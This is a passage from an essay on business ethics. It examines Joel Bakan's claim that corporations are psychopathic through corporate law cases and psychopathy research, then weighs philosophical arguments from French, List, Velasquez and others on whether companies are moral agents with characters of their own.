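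A commenter on Business Ethics Blog argued that anyone who refuses to judge companies by criteria meant for human beings must also refuse them the benefits of personhood. But a company can own a warehouse and be liable for its debts without having an inner life. The commenter's argument is stronger against rights that seem to protect something personal. Bakan gives the example of a tobacco company that persuaded the Supreme Court of Canada that advertising restrictions violated its freedom of expression. If a company claims to have opinions, critics can fairly ask about its character. One reply is that courts often protect advertising for the sake of the people who might want to hear it.

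### What the law asks of managers

Bakan's boldest legal claim is that corporate social responsibility is illegal whenever it is genuine. He relies partly on *Dodge v. Ford*. In 1916 Henry Ford cancelled a dividend to cut the price of the Model T. John and Horace Dodge, shareholders who wanted the money to start their own car company, sued him. Ford said in court that business was "a service, not a bonanza", but the Dodges won. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders.

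In an older English case, *Hutton v. West Cork Railway Company*, Lord Bowen allowed that directors could be kind to workers if it was good for the company. They might treat all the porters at a station to tea in the country, for example, because a company that never gave its workers more than their contracts required would soon have no workers. In an interview with Beers (2004), *All About Psychopath, Inc*, Bakan concluded that an executive who spends extra money to keep a river clean, and says that this will cost the shareholders but is good for the environment, is breaking the law, and that the shareholders could sue and win.

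Courts give managers more freedom than this suggests. In *Dodge v. Ford* itself, the Michigan Supreme Court made Ford pay the dividend but let him go ahead with an expansion that the Dodges also opposed, remarking that judges are not business experts. Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, and do not second-guess a decision unless a shareholder can show something like fraud, a conflict of interest or gross carelessness.

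*Shlensky v. Wrigley* is similar to Bakan's river example. A shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued because the club's president refused to install floodlights for night games. The shareholder claimed that this was losing the club money, and that the president was acting out of concern for the neighbourhood and a belief that baseball is a daytime sport. An Illinois court dismissed the suit in 1968, partly because the state of the neighbourhood might matter to the club in the long run.

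Bakan's executive is at greater legal risk than the president of the Cubs because the executive announces that shareholders will lose. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the founder and the chief executive of the classified-ads website Craigslist had adopted to protect its culture of public service. The judge held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. The American Bar Association, which Bakan quotes, says that directors may consider other people's interests if they can find "some reasonable relationship" to the shareholders' long-term interests. Almost any decent act can pass that test if the company expects to be around in thirty years. Bakan is therefore nearly right that managers must justify their decisions by shareholders' interests, but he greatly understates what they may do for other people.

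The law also varies between countries and kinds of company. Bakan told Beers in January 2004 that Canadian law was the same as American law on this point. That October the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that directors owe their duty to the corporation, whose interests are not simply those of its shareholders, and may consider employees, consumers and the environment. In the United States, Maryland created the benefit corporation in 2010, and Delaware passed its own version in 2013. The directors of a Delaware benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a factory's neighbours must rely on its owners to do so.

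Bakan now acknowledges these changes. In the 2024 essay he writes that the law permits and sometimes requires companies to consider stakeholders, and that it allows benefit corporations, but that shareholder value still comes first. This position is more defensible than his 2004 one, and it supports a milder charge. A company that puts profit first and other people second is not wholly indifferent to them, because it would choose the cleaner of two equally profitable processes.

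Investors may constrain managers where the law does not. DiZerega argues that chief executives who let other values reduce the share price invite a hostile takeover by people who think the shares are worth more. Bakan tells a similar story about Anita Roddick, who founded the cosmetics chain the Body Shop and used it to campaign for human rights and the environment. After the company went public and brought in new management, Roddick wanted every shop to protest against the World Trade Organization, and the company refused. She came to call going public a "pact with the Devil". This is good evidence that pressure from investors can silence a founder, but the pressure varies. DiZerega thinks that Howard Schultz, who built up Starbucks, could give its workers unusually generous health benefits because his success protected him. Since some companies escape the pressure, it cannot show that all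 companies have the same disorder.

### Treating people only as means

In diZerega's pure case, everything in a corporation's world is a means of making money, an obstacle to it or irrelevant. Bakan looks for this attitude even in good works. His main example is the drug company Pfizer, which gave African countries free Zithromax to prevent trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness. Its chief executive, Hank McKinnell, explained that the gifts cost the company almost nothing, pleased doctors and made employees proud. When Doctors Without Borders set up a trachoma programme in Mali, it turned down the free drug and paid for a generic version, because Pfizer might one day stop donating it.

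Bakan also reports that of 1,400 new drugs the industry developed between 1975 and 1999, 13 were for tropical diseases and three for tuberculosis. One would expect these numbers from companies that gave no weight to patients who could not pay, but companies that gave those patients a little weight might have developed much the same drugs.

Pfizer also provides evidence against the claim. In the early 1980s Tom Kline, who managed its Brooklyn plant, escaped from muggers on a subway platform. While hiding from them, he decided to improve the neighbourhood and fight the company's plan to close the plant. The plant stayed open, and Pfizer paid for a security system at the station and helped fund a school. McKinnell later justified the security system as a way to recruit good staff. That may be true, but Kline's decision seems to have come before the business case. Friedman told Bakan that social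 responsibility is acceptable when it is an insincere way of selling things. Kline's project looks more like a kind act with a selfish excuse, and the law's loose test makes such excuses easy to find. The kindness had limits, since Pfizer closed the plant in 2008.

A manager who followed the mandate literally would treat everyone but the shareholders as a means. Real managers have consciences and some room to act on them, so one has to examine each company to learn how far it treats people this way.

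### The six criteria

The film compares the corporation with six diagnostic criteria. Three closely follow the World Health Organization's description of dissocial personality disorder, and the other three follow the DSM's description of antisocial personality disorder. None of the six comes from Hare's checklist. Both manuals also list features that the film leaves out, such as impulsivity in the DSM.

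| Criterion | Does it follow from a duty to put profit first? |
|---|---|
| Callous unconcern for the feelings of others | As indifference, yes; as an emotional defect, no |
| Incapacity to maintain enduring relationships | No |
| Reckless disregard for the safety of others | Partly, because of limited liability |
| Deceitfulness | No |
| Incapacity to experience guilt | No, though it may be true of every organisation |
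| Failure to obey laws and social norms | No |

Companies abandon people when it is profitable. Bakan quotes a vice president of the Canadian firm Nortel who said that companies "owe no allegiance to Canada". But lasting relationships are often profitable too, as Lord Bowen saw, and Pfizer stayed in one part of Brooklyn for more than 150 years. A clinician would not see a person with that record as incapable of attachment.

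The corporate form does more to explain recklessness. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and Bakan quotes a Victorian member of parliament who warned that this would give traders a limited chance of loss and an unlimited chance of gain. Suppose a company with assets of 50 considers a venture that is equally likely to earn 100 or to do 300 of damage to other people. If the venture fails, the victims can collect only 50. On average, the owners gain 25 (half of 100 minus half of 50), but everyone together loses 100 (half of 300 minus half of 100). A company that cared only about its owners would go ahead, whereas a sole trader with 300 in the bank would not, because he would have to pay for all the damage. The effect is weaker for a very rich company, which has more to lose.

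Bakan's most vivid example of deceit is Marc Barry, a corporate spy who boasted of setting up a fake recruitment firm to extract secrets from his clients' rivals. Barry said that he had worked for more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. If so, many large companies have paid a professional liar, but that does not show that a duty to shareholders requires lying. Hare told Bakan that companies pay their fines and carry on as before, because the fines are trivial beside the profits. This is no doubt true of some companies, but the duty to shareholders does not require lawbreaking either. American courts treat directors who knowingly break the law for profit as disloyal to the company, even if the company gains from it.

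The guilt criterion raises a different kind of problem. According to a page of quotations on dicinema.it, Friedman asks in the film whether a building can have moral opinions. If companies are like buildings in this respect, they lack guilt, but so do hospitals and orchestras, so the criterion cannot distinguish organizations that seek profit from those that don't.

### One patient or many

Chris MacDonald objects that the film assembles one patient from the symptoms of dozens of companies. His objection is strongest against the criteria that depend on conduct. If one company commits fraud and another spills oil, it does not follow that any single company is both deceitful and reckless. Bakan could answer that he is diagnosing the corporate form, and that the companies in the film only illustrate what the form compels. That answer would be fair for indifference, which he derives from the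 legal mandate. But the mandate does not require lying or lawbreaking, so for those he would need a proper sample of companies or a full history of one.

MacDonald also thinks the film does practical damage, because viewers who dismiss all profit-seeking companies may lose interest in how to govern and regulate particular ones. This criticism seems less fair to Bakan, who told Beers that he wanted new kinds of regulation and thought it utopian to talk of fundamentally changing capitalism.

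Hare has argued both sides. On camera, he said that companies would have all the characteristics of psychopathy, and he called "the corporation of that sort" the prototypical psychopath. Bakan also reports in the book that Hare found a close match. But two years later, in *Snakes in Suits*, Hare and Babiak objected that the film judged corporations in general by a carefully selected group. They compared this to concluding from the most dangerous criminals that every criminal is a psychopath. They wrote that some companies in a random set might meet the usual criteria, but most would not.

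They also said that the producers had described the word as a metaphor for the worst companies. "Of that sort" may mean that Hare had only such companies in mind from the start. But other remarks he makes in the film are plainly about corporations in general, such as his remark that they would avoid responsibility "almost routinely I would imagine". The last three words may be the most important, because Hare was imagining how a checklist would come out, and nobody had scored a company on it. Neither his remarks on camera nor the later estimate that most companies would pass reports a measurement, but the later estimate describes how somebody could make one.

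The Economist's *Are Corporations Psychopathic?* (2004) accepted much of the film's analysis but disputed the cause. It traced the idea to the German sociologist Max Weber, who thought that people working as cogs in any large bureaucracy lose touch with ordinary morals. On this view, states are more dangerous psychopaths than companies because they have more power and are less accountable. The filmmakers replied that the state was not their subject, which the reviewer conceded. If an organisation's size and division of labour are enough to produce indifference, a nationalised mine could be as callous as a private one. But the objective may well matter too. In Armstrong's experiment, the boards were all the same size and their decisions changed with their instructions and information, which suggests that the objective has an effect of its own.

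### Fighting personhood with a person

A scholar of rhetoric argued in 2022 that Bakan's label strengthens what it attacks, because calling a corporation a psychopath means talking about it as a person. The scholar sees the idea that corporations are persons as a main source of the persuasive power of neoliberalism, the outlook that favours free markets and light regulation. The scholar grants that Bakan's argument is easy to digest, but thinks opponents of corporate power should reconsider it.

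Stibbe, who openly sympathises with the film's aims, sees the same feature as a strength. People already talk about companies as persons, and he finds corporations described as refusing, wishing and feeling throughout a large collection of ordinary British English. Campaigners are unlikely to change such a deep habit, but they can change which conclusions people draw from it. Company lawyers argue that because people have a right to privacy, their company does too. They are less keen to argue that companies also have responsibilities because people do, and the film extends the comparison to those responsibilities.

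Later events give the critic only modest support. Stibbe notes that the Occupy movement called for an end to corporate personhood, and that New York's city council backed a constitutional amendment in 2012 to limit it. People were evidently still attacking corporate personhood after eight years of hearing companies called psychopaths. But the label does have the kind of weakness the critic describes, because a company accused of lacking a conscience can respond by announcing that it has acquired one.

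### Companies that profess a conscience

Many companies gave that answer. Bakan told The Georgia Straight (*The New Corporation reveals dramatic new story line*) that by the time he attended a tenth-anniversary screening of the film, inequality and climate change had got worse and corporations had grown more powerful, but were now presenting themselves as saviours. In 2020 he and Jennifer Abbott released a sequel, *The New Corporation*. One of its central figures is Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, who speaks proudly of his efforts to revive Detroit. The film shows that banks, including his, had contributed to the financial crisis in which many people in the city lost their homes.

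The sequel keeps the diagnosis and adds a symptom, the use of charm or ingratiation to get one's way. The filmmakers present this as an amendment to the definition of the disorder, though charm had been part of Cleckley's description since 1941. The addition makes the diagnosis harder to test. If a company that pollutes is callous and a company that cleans up is being charming, no conduct could count against the charge. Bakan needs cases that would distinguish charm from genuine good conduct, such as a company that does good at its owners' expense when nobody is watching. He would presumably say that such cases are rare, and he may be right, but that claim about how companies behave needs evidence.

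His 2024 essay makes a better argument, which does not depend on psychology. Companies have claimed to have a conscience before. In 1908 the telephone company AT&T began to advertise itself as a "friend and neighbor", and in the 1920s large firms spoke of their duty to workers and the public. Bakan thinks they did so partly to keep governments from regulating them. After the crash of 1929 few people believed them, and the Roosevelt administration imposed legal controls. Bakan thinks today's companies are repeating the pattern when they promise to regulate themselves while lobbying against laws that would protect the same values. He would object even to a sincere promise, because nobody elected the executives who make it.

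In 2004, Bakan preferred regulation to new corporate charters because of the same concern. He told Beers that if a charter required a company to respect the environment, the company's own managers would decide how. Daneke and Bakan disagree about the remedy, since Daneke suspected that outside control could leave firms less socialised. Bakan might be satisfied with a firm that obeys its regulators without having learned to care about anyone, but Daneke would not be.

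### The impulsive patient

Bakan's faith in regulation does not fit well with his diagnosis. Stricter rules work on companies that weigh penalties against profits, but the people clinicians call psychopaths are bad at weighing risks against rewards. Schwenkenbecher quotes the philosopher Neil Levy as saying that psychopaths' lack of prudence distinguishes them from ordinary habitual criminals. They commit crimes when the risk of arrest is extremely high, and will risk a large haul for a small gain. If companies were like that, heavier fines would probably do little to deter them.

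Another philosopher, Jeanette Kennett, thinks that psychopaths have no compelling ends. In her view, people who neither notice nor care when they undermine a value they claim to hold do not really hold it. Bakan's corporation, by contrast, has a single end that overrides everything else.

Enron comes closer to the clinical picture. The energy company published reports on its social responsibility, supported museums and promised to cut its emissions before its executives' fraud destroyed it. Bakan attributes the collapse to ordinary corporate traits taken to the extreme. But a company that took its duty to shareholders to the extreme would not have ruined them, and Bakan also writes that the scandals of those years violated the companies' own self-interest. Enron's executives seem to have been robbing the company rather than serving it.

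The comparison is partly sound. Some psychologists divide psychopathy into three traits that can vary separately: meanness, or lack of regard for others; boldness; and disinhibition, or poor impulse control. On their model, a cool maximiser could score very high on meanness and low on disinhibition. That describes the company in the film fairly well, and anyone who considers meanness central to psychopathy will think the label fits. But the label is still a poor guide to what the company will do next, because a patient with Levy's kind of psychopathy would waste the profits.

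### Psychopathic companies and psychopathic managers

Hare told Bakan that much of what people do as corporate operatives could be called psychopathic, but that executives are not psychopaths, because they go home to families and friends they love. Darcy MacPherson, a professor of corporate law who reviewed the book, wondered whether this is too lenient, since not every illness shows its symptoms in every situation. Perhaps executives have a pathology that appears only when they make decisions for the company.

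MacPherson's suggestion describes something real, but "pathology" seems the wrong name for it. Clinicians look for traits that persist across settings. Armstrong's students acted ruthlessly within 45 minutes of joining an imaginary board, and it would be odd to say that they were ill only for the length of the exercise. Their behaviour came with the role, and if that is also true of executives, a company can act like a psychopath while everyone who runs it is healthy, which is what Bakan believes.

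Other writers think the managers themselves are the problem. DiZerega argues that an organisation which behaves like a rational sociopath will tend to promote sociopathic people over equally talented colleagues, because they are more comfortable with its decisions and better at manipulating others. He adapts this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who tried to explain why the worst people rise to the top of totalitarian parties. The mechanism is plausible, and Babiak, Neumann and Hare found some support for the part about manipulation. The professionals in their study with more psychopathic traits impressed colleagues as communicators, although they got worse ratings for their performance. But diZerega presents the mechanism as a tendency and illustrates it with a few companies. One of his readers, David Emanuel Andersson, replied that only a study of many firms could show whether the worst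 or the best usually rise, and guessed that the result would be a mixture.

The popular figures for psychopaths in business cannot settle this. An essay in the *New York Times* claimed that one in ten people who work on Wall Street is a clinical psychopath, and many readers attributed the number to Hare. In a correction printed in Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath*, Hare said that neither he nor his colleagues had produced it. In their study, about eight of the 203 professionals (4%) scored high enough to count as psychopathic for research purposes. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 8%. This sample was not random, and Hare said that nobody should generalise from it to managers, chief executives or the financial industry.

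Researchers would also have to agree on whom to count. Legal scholars writing for the Oxford Law Blogs (2020) about managers with psychopathic traits below the clinical threshold named definition as the first difficulty. They thought criminal, contract and company law could all help control such managers, but only to a degree. Most law acts after the harm, when prevention would work better, and the law also protects individual rights and forbids discrimination by status. An employer who refused to promote people because of their scores might punish some who had never hurt anyone. If Bakan is right about the mandate, the kinder managers promoted instead would soon be under pressure to make many of the same decisions.

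## Whether an organisation is an agent with a character

Rio Tinto was literally callous at Juukan Gorge only if the company itself, and not just its managers, can act for reasons and has a lasting way of treating other people's interests. Ordinary speech is little help in deciding whether it meets these conditions. Lampert points out in *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* that people say General Motors is reopening a plant as easily as they say "My car is burning fuel", though nobody thinks a car has duties.

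### French's decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French gave the classic argument that a company can itself be an agent. In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), he held that a company is an agent if it intended some of the things it did, and if saying so is not just shorthand for what its directors intended. His argument relies on what he called the Corporate Internal Decision (CID) structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who reports to whom and who may decide what, and a set of rules, mostly found in company policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the company's.

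A company's rules and structure determine which of its employees' acts count as acts of the company. Suppose a manager at a mine signs an order for explosives. If the manager has the authority to sign such orders, and the order carries out an approved plan for the mine, then the company has ordered explosives, and its reason is to reach the ore, even if the manager was thinking only of finishing the paperwork. If the manager used the same form to get explosives for private use, the order would not count as the company's decision under its rules.

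In French's example, three Gulf Oil executives vote on whether the company should join a uranium cartel. They base their votes on reports that many departments have written and reviewed, so any one writer's private motives have little effect on the reports. If one executive voted yes only to please a superior, Gulf Oil could still have joined the cartel for the commercial reasons in the reports.

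This shows that a company's official reasons can differ from the motives of the people who act for it. It is less clear that the company has an intention, rather than a policy that some people wrote and others followed. A parliament's rules turn raised hands into a law, but concluding that the parliament wanted the law requires a further argument. French's critics can accept everything about the explosives and still say that "the company intended to reach the ore" is a convenient summary. A better argument would rest on a judgement that belongs to the company and that its members don't share.

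### A conclusion that most members reject

*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) makes such an argument, drawing on List's work with the philosopher Philip Pettit. The argument starts from a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma. Suppose the three directors of the factory with the dirty process A agree to run A if and only if the smoke is legal and A will be the most profitable process even after any lawsuits. They disagree about whether these two conditions are met.

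| | Is the smoke legal? | Will A pay, even after lawsuits? | Should we run A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the directors vote on the last question, they will reject A by two votes to one. The company will then have accepted that the smoke is legal, that A will pay and that it should run A if both are true, while refusing to run A. It could not coherently explain this to a bank or a regulator. The directors could instead vote only on the first two questions and let the answer to the third follow from them. The company would then run A, although two of its three directors think it should not.

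List's example is a court that must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if three premises are all true, and each of the three judges rejects a different one. If the court votes on each premise separately, all three pass two to one, and the court finds the defendant liable even though every judge thinks the defendant is not.

A cleverer voting rule won't remove the difficulty altogether. List and Pettit proved that a democratically organised group cannot be sure of reaching consistent judgements on several connected questions if it follows the majority on each one. To stay consistent, it must in some cases depart from what most of its members think. The group may also have settled the premises long before. Shoemaker (2019) explains in *Blameworthy but Unblamable* that Pettit thinks groups are under pressure to keep their decisions in line with earlier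 ones. If the directors had agreed in January that the smoke was legal and in March that A would pay, they might have little left to decide in June.

The pattern need not be common. If each director were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views about the two premises, there would be 64 equally likely boards, and six (about 9%) would show it. The pattern would probably be rarer among directors who read the same reports.

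List and Pettit's point is that this can happen at all. To predict what the company will do, an outsider has to know what it has already accepted and how it draws conclusions, much as with a person. Counting how many directors think it should run A is not enough. In this sense the company has a view of its own. List accepts that this view still depends entirely on the directors' votes and the procedure they agreed to. Lampert compares the procedure to a computer that calculates the logical result of whatever premises people feed into it. The company's view is also fragile, because the two unhappy directors could reopen one of the premises once they saw where the argument was leading. If directors always did this, the company would end up agreeing with its members, so it has a separate view only if they sometimes defer to the procedure.

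Even so, the example shows how a company might do something ruthless that most of its directors oppose. The neighbours' health is missing from the table because neither of the two questions the directors chose before voting was about it. Voting this way could also make a company kinder than its board. If the questions were whether the smoke makes people ill and whether the factory can afford a filter that would stop it, the same pattern of answers would lead the company to buy a filter that two of its three directors did not want.

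### From agent to moral agent

Having a view of one's own is only part of being an agent. List defines an intentional agent as anything that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. Even a thermostat can qualify, with a measured temperature as its belief and a target temperature as its goal. Rio Tinto very probably qualifies too.

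List uses an argument from scientific practice to answer the sceptical view that both cases are only figures of speech. Economists explain what firms do, and students of international relations explain what states do, by treating them as having goals and beliefs. If scientists cannot explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, that is a good but inconclusive reason to think that it really has the property. A sceptic could object that, in principle, someone could explain Rio Tinto's conduct without attributing goals to it, by following each of its tens of thousands of employees. But someone could also, in principle, explain a person's conduct by following each neuron, and few people conclude from this that people have no goals.

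Since thermostats are agents in this sense, agency alone says nothing about character. List therefore sets three further conditions that a group must meet before anyone can fairly hold it responsible:

1. **Moral agency.** It is an intentional agent that can make judgements about whether its choices are right or wrong, and those judgements can guide what it does.
2. **Relevant information.** It has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
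3. **Free choice.** It has the freedom and control that the choice requires.

Rio Tinto easily meets the second condition, because it had commissioned the survey that established how important the rock shelters were. It also seems to meet the third, because it had considered other plans for the pit that would have spared them. Company law usually leaves a company free to make such a choice.

The first condition is harder. List sees no reason why a company could not have procedures for judging whether its plans are wrong and acting on the answer, but whether a particular company has them depends on how people have organised it. List suggests that the state make such procedures a condition of the charter or licence of any group powerful enough to do great harm.

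This is a problem for anyone who calls companies callous because they consider only profit. A company whose procedures had no place for any other question would fail the first condition. It would be an agent in the way a shark is, and it would be just as odd to call it callous. The word fits better when a company could have treated the harm as a reason to stop and did not. For example, it fits a company that ignores its heritage department better than one that has never had such a department.

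### The case that only people act

The American philosopher Manuel Velasquez has long thought that all this starts from a mistake. On his view, an act belongs to whoever forms the intention to do it and carries it out by moving their own body. A company has no mind to form intentions and no body to move. Particular people planned and set off the blast at Juukan Gorge. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he holds that individual members are always causally responsible for anything a company does. When people attribute intentions to the company itself, they are speaking as if it had them. They may be describing its behaviour, as when someone says that a plant turns its leaves to catch the light. They may also be prescribing what its members should do, as when a firm gives its staff a goal by announcing that it intends to halve its emissions.

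Velasquez also objects to a common argument for corporate agents, which he traces to the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part. A company may have done something that no single member did, but this does not make the company an additional agent, just as three people carrying a piano that none of them could lift alone does not imply a fourth mover.

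List would agree about the piano, because he distinguishes group agents from people who merely act together on a shared plan, such as carrying furniture downstairs. Each mover wants the piano to reach the van, whereas two of the three directors in the table don't want the company to run A. Velasquez could reply that all three directors want to follow the procedure, and that there is no intention beyond their willingness to do so. The two sides would then disagree about whether the procedure's result counts as an intention, though not about what happens in the boardroom.

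List also argues that a company's acts can depend on its members without being their acts, just as a person's actions depend on the visual cortex and the muscles but are performed by the person. Directors, unlike muscles, are agents themselves, but List replies that if an agent took over the work of part of someone's brain, the person's actions would still be their own. The analogy makes it easier to see how one agent could be composed of others, but it does not show that companies are such agents, since people have experiences and a single body that unite their parts.

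Lampert makes a different objection, which would stand even if Velasquez were wrong about intentions. Many things that are not moral agents have intentions in the loose sense that French and List need. A chess computer intends, in this sense, to answer a king's pawn opening. Another example, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is an apple tree that blossoms in late autumn because somebody has tricked it into "thinking" that spring has come by lighting a small fire beneath it. Lampert argues that a definition of a rational agent loose enough to include companies will also include chess computers, while one strict enough to pick out moral agents will exclude companies.

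Lampert considers whether a company could become a moral agent by building moral rules into its procedures, just as it can build in logical rules. Someone could program a robot to follow moral rules, and it might be pleasant to be around, but it would not be regulating its own conduct. The rules would only describe what the robot was going to do. Lampert adopts three conditions for personhood from Dennett: a person must be able to attribute intentions to those who attribute intentions to it, communicate in words and be self-conscious. Lampert argues that a company clearly fails these conditions and so cannot be a moral agent, because only a moral person can be one.

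The first two conditions do not exclude companies as clearly as Lampert thinks. An airline that cuts its fares because it expects a rival to expect a price war is attributing intentions to the rival, at least as much as it does anything else. Companies also routinely communicate in words. Pettit bases his defence of corporate responsibility on this ability in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. He argues that anything conversable is fit to be held responsible, and that companies are conversable. If someone accuses Rio Tinto of breaking a promise, an authorised reply commits the company and not just the spokesperson. Self-consciousness is much harder to find in a company, and may be the condition Lampert's argument depends on.

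The robot also differs from most companies in that it can only apply the rules it has, while a company's rules are applied by people who can see that a case is new. Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, calls this ability moral reflexivity and thinks that moral agency requires it. She concedes that it belongs to the members and not to the company, so she calls companies moral actors rather than moral agents. She means that they can hold and express moral positions of their own, such as the position that warehouse workers' backs matter less than fast delivery. This seems a sensible compromise, because a company can understand a moral reason only through its members, but how much their understanding affects its decisions depends on the company.

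The deniers also worry that blaming the company may let the individuals who did the damage escape, while any punishment falls on shareholders and employees who had no part in it. The philosopher David Rönnegard, whose book *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* appeared in 2015, holds that talk of a company's moral responsibilities can only be metaphorical, and that citizens who want companies to behave differently should press for laws. Lampert similarly proposes treating corporate social responsibility as a political goal.

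Defenders answer that blaming only individuals can also misdirect blame, or leave nobody to receive it. List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found dreadful safety standards throughout the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, which was, in the words of one much-quoted verdict, "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Yet no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match what had happened. List accepts that managers who carried out a decision, directors or owners who authorised it, and founders or policymakers who designed the organisation may all be responsible for their own parts, but he denies that these shares must add up to the full responsibility.

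As List himself recognises, the argument from the ferry disaster is weaker than it looks. There may be terrible outcomes for which nobody is fully responsible, even if we want someone to blame. In *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, Caulfield and Laufer (2019) argue that the need to hold companies responsible cannot be a premise in an argument that companies are the kind of thing people can hold responsible. They complain that much of the literature reasons this way, and cite the business ethicist Patricia Werhane, who defended the idea of companies as secondary moral agents partly on the ground that companies would otherwise be let off. Caulfield and Laufer do not deny that companies could be moral agents.

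Another objection is that the defenders' argument has an implausible implication. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* argues that if companies are moral agents, they satisfy the requirements for voting in elections. List can resist this because he does not derive rights from agency. He thinks that only beings capable of experience have rights for their own sake, and that companies are not such beings. In his view, a company should have a right only when this serves people, and giving it a vote presumably would not. But this reply commits him to saying that something can do wrong without being able to feel anything, which many philosophers doubt.

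### What character adds to a goal

If a company can be an agent, as the defenders claim, its character would still be more than its goal. An objective function ranks outcomes that somebody has already described, while a character trait also affects what the company notices before there are any outcomes to rank.

Two hypothetical paint makers, Ashdown and Brill, have the same instruction from their owners to make as much profit as possible. Both use a solvent that leaves a residue in a nearby stream. Nobody foresaw this, and no law covers it. Changing to another solvent would cost either firm $2 million. If the residue makes people ill and they trace it to the firm, the firm will have to pay $15 million. Changing therefore raises expected profit if the chance of having to pay is greater than 2/15, or about 13%.

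At each firm a technician reports dead fish. Ashdown's incident form has boxes only for legal breaches and production delays. The dead fish are neither, so the supervisor files the report and the firm carries on. At Brill any employee who suspects that the firm is hurting someone can take the matter to the senior managers, who must reply. The managers have the water tested, talk to people downstream and change the solvent.

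If the owners asked for an explanation, Ashdown's managers could say they put the chance of a claim at 5%, and Brill's could say they put it at 20%. Nobody has the data to prove either estimate wrong, and both sets of managers could sincerely say they were maximising profit. Yet the people downstream would be right to think better of Brill. The firms differ in what their staff noticed, who had to answer and how they treated a danger they could not measure, and none of these differences is part of the objective.

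Now suppose both firms learn that nobody could ever trace the residue, so the old solvent is more profitable for both. If Brill goes back to the old solvent, its attentiveness was a kind of prudence. If Brill keeps the cleaner one, it is no longer maximising profit.

Traits can therefore affect decisions only where the goal leaves a choice open. For a perfect maximiser with complete information, the objective would settle every choice except ties. Real managers have to guess, and they usually consider only a few of their options. For this reason, a profit goal is weaker evidence of a ruthless character than critics often suppose, though the evidence is stronger the more literally a company pursues that goal.

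### Traits that belong to the group

Brill's concern might just be the concern of the people who work there. Philosophers who write about the virtues and vices of groups usually test for this by asking whether a group can have a trait that its members lack, or lack a trait that they all have. If it can, the group's trait is not the sum of theirs. Reza Lahroodi, writing in 2007 about intellectual virtues, gave the example of a church committee whose members are each open-minded in private but narrow-minded when they meet as a committee.

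Hormio describes a similar case in business, an imaginary online retailer called Atlantis. It prides itself on very fast deliveries and spends as little as it can on safety, so many warehouse workers leave with back injuries. Its directors could still think safety is important. In one version of the story, each director votes for two areas for investment, and too few choose safety. If every director ranked safety third out of a dozen priorities, it would get no votes, and the company would neglect something all its directors thought fairly important.

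A single result of this kind isn't a trait, because an odd vote may never be repeated. Hormio finds the stable element in a company's ethos, the spirit and culture that its goals and beliefs express. It includes the questions the company treats as its concern and the answers it has accepted. New managers learn both, and they usually discuss decisions in those terms whatever they think privately. At Ashdown, the firm did not treat the dead fish as its concern. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker also treats ethos as the counterpart of a person's motives. She allows that an institution can be at fault because its ethos is bad or because it carries out a good ethos badly. The second fault is common among companies with admirable codes of conduct, and it seems closer to negligence or hypocrisy than to having no conscience.

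An ethos can also outlast everyone who holds it. Hormio notes that the University of Oxford has no members in common with the University of Oxford of 1478 but is still the same institution. For most of that time it excluded women, and it would be strange to explain this by the personal attitudes of whoever was teaching there in a given year. The concealment at Olympus, which survived several chief executives, looks like a collective trait for the same reason. But its survival is not conclusive evidence, because each new executive faced the same reasons to keep quiet, and a series of people responding separately to the same pressure could have produced the same record.

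The boards in Armstrong's experiment behaved very differently depending on their instructions and the figures in front of them. Psychologists who get results like this with individuals often conclude that the situation explains more than character does. The same conclusion about corporate character is less obvious, because a person's instructions come from outside, while a company's standing instructions, forms and voting rules are part of the company. If a board sells a dangerous drug because its papers never include an estimate of the deaths, the papers are part of each director's situation and also part of the firm's character. A company's character may therefore be much easier to change than a person's. Ashdown could improve its character by redesigning a form, as long as someone reads the form.

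To pass a fair test for callousness, a firm would therefore have to disregard harm in many different cases, including new ones, and continue to do so as its staff changed. Its members' private attitudes would have to be a poor guide to its decisions, or else the trait might be theirs rather than the firm's. The firm would also need some way of learning about the harm, because a firm that could not have known was at most careless about finding out. Townsend Thoresen probably meets much of the same test for sloppiness. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were shut, and managers had refused. Whether the company was also callous depends on whether the managers saw the danger and dismissed it, or never thought about it properly.

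### Whether the corporate form is bad by nature

If some companies have good characters and others have bad ones, the corporate form cannot make every company sociopathic, but it might still push them all in that direction. Rich (2016) takes this possibility seriously in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*. Rich believes that companies are moral agents and even have emotions, and so has to explain why they so often seem to be bad agents.

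One explanation is that a company distances people from the results of what they do. Limited liability creates financial distance, and there may also be moral distance. The philosopher Elizabeth Wolgast argued that when one person acts on behalf of another, responsibility is divided, and people find it easier to do things their own moral instincts would forbid. At a mine, a geologist only reports where the ore is, an executive only approves a budget and a contractor only drills the holes. Members of a group may also follow one another into wrongdoing without thinking about their own part in it.

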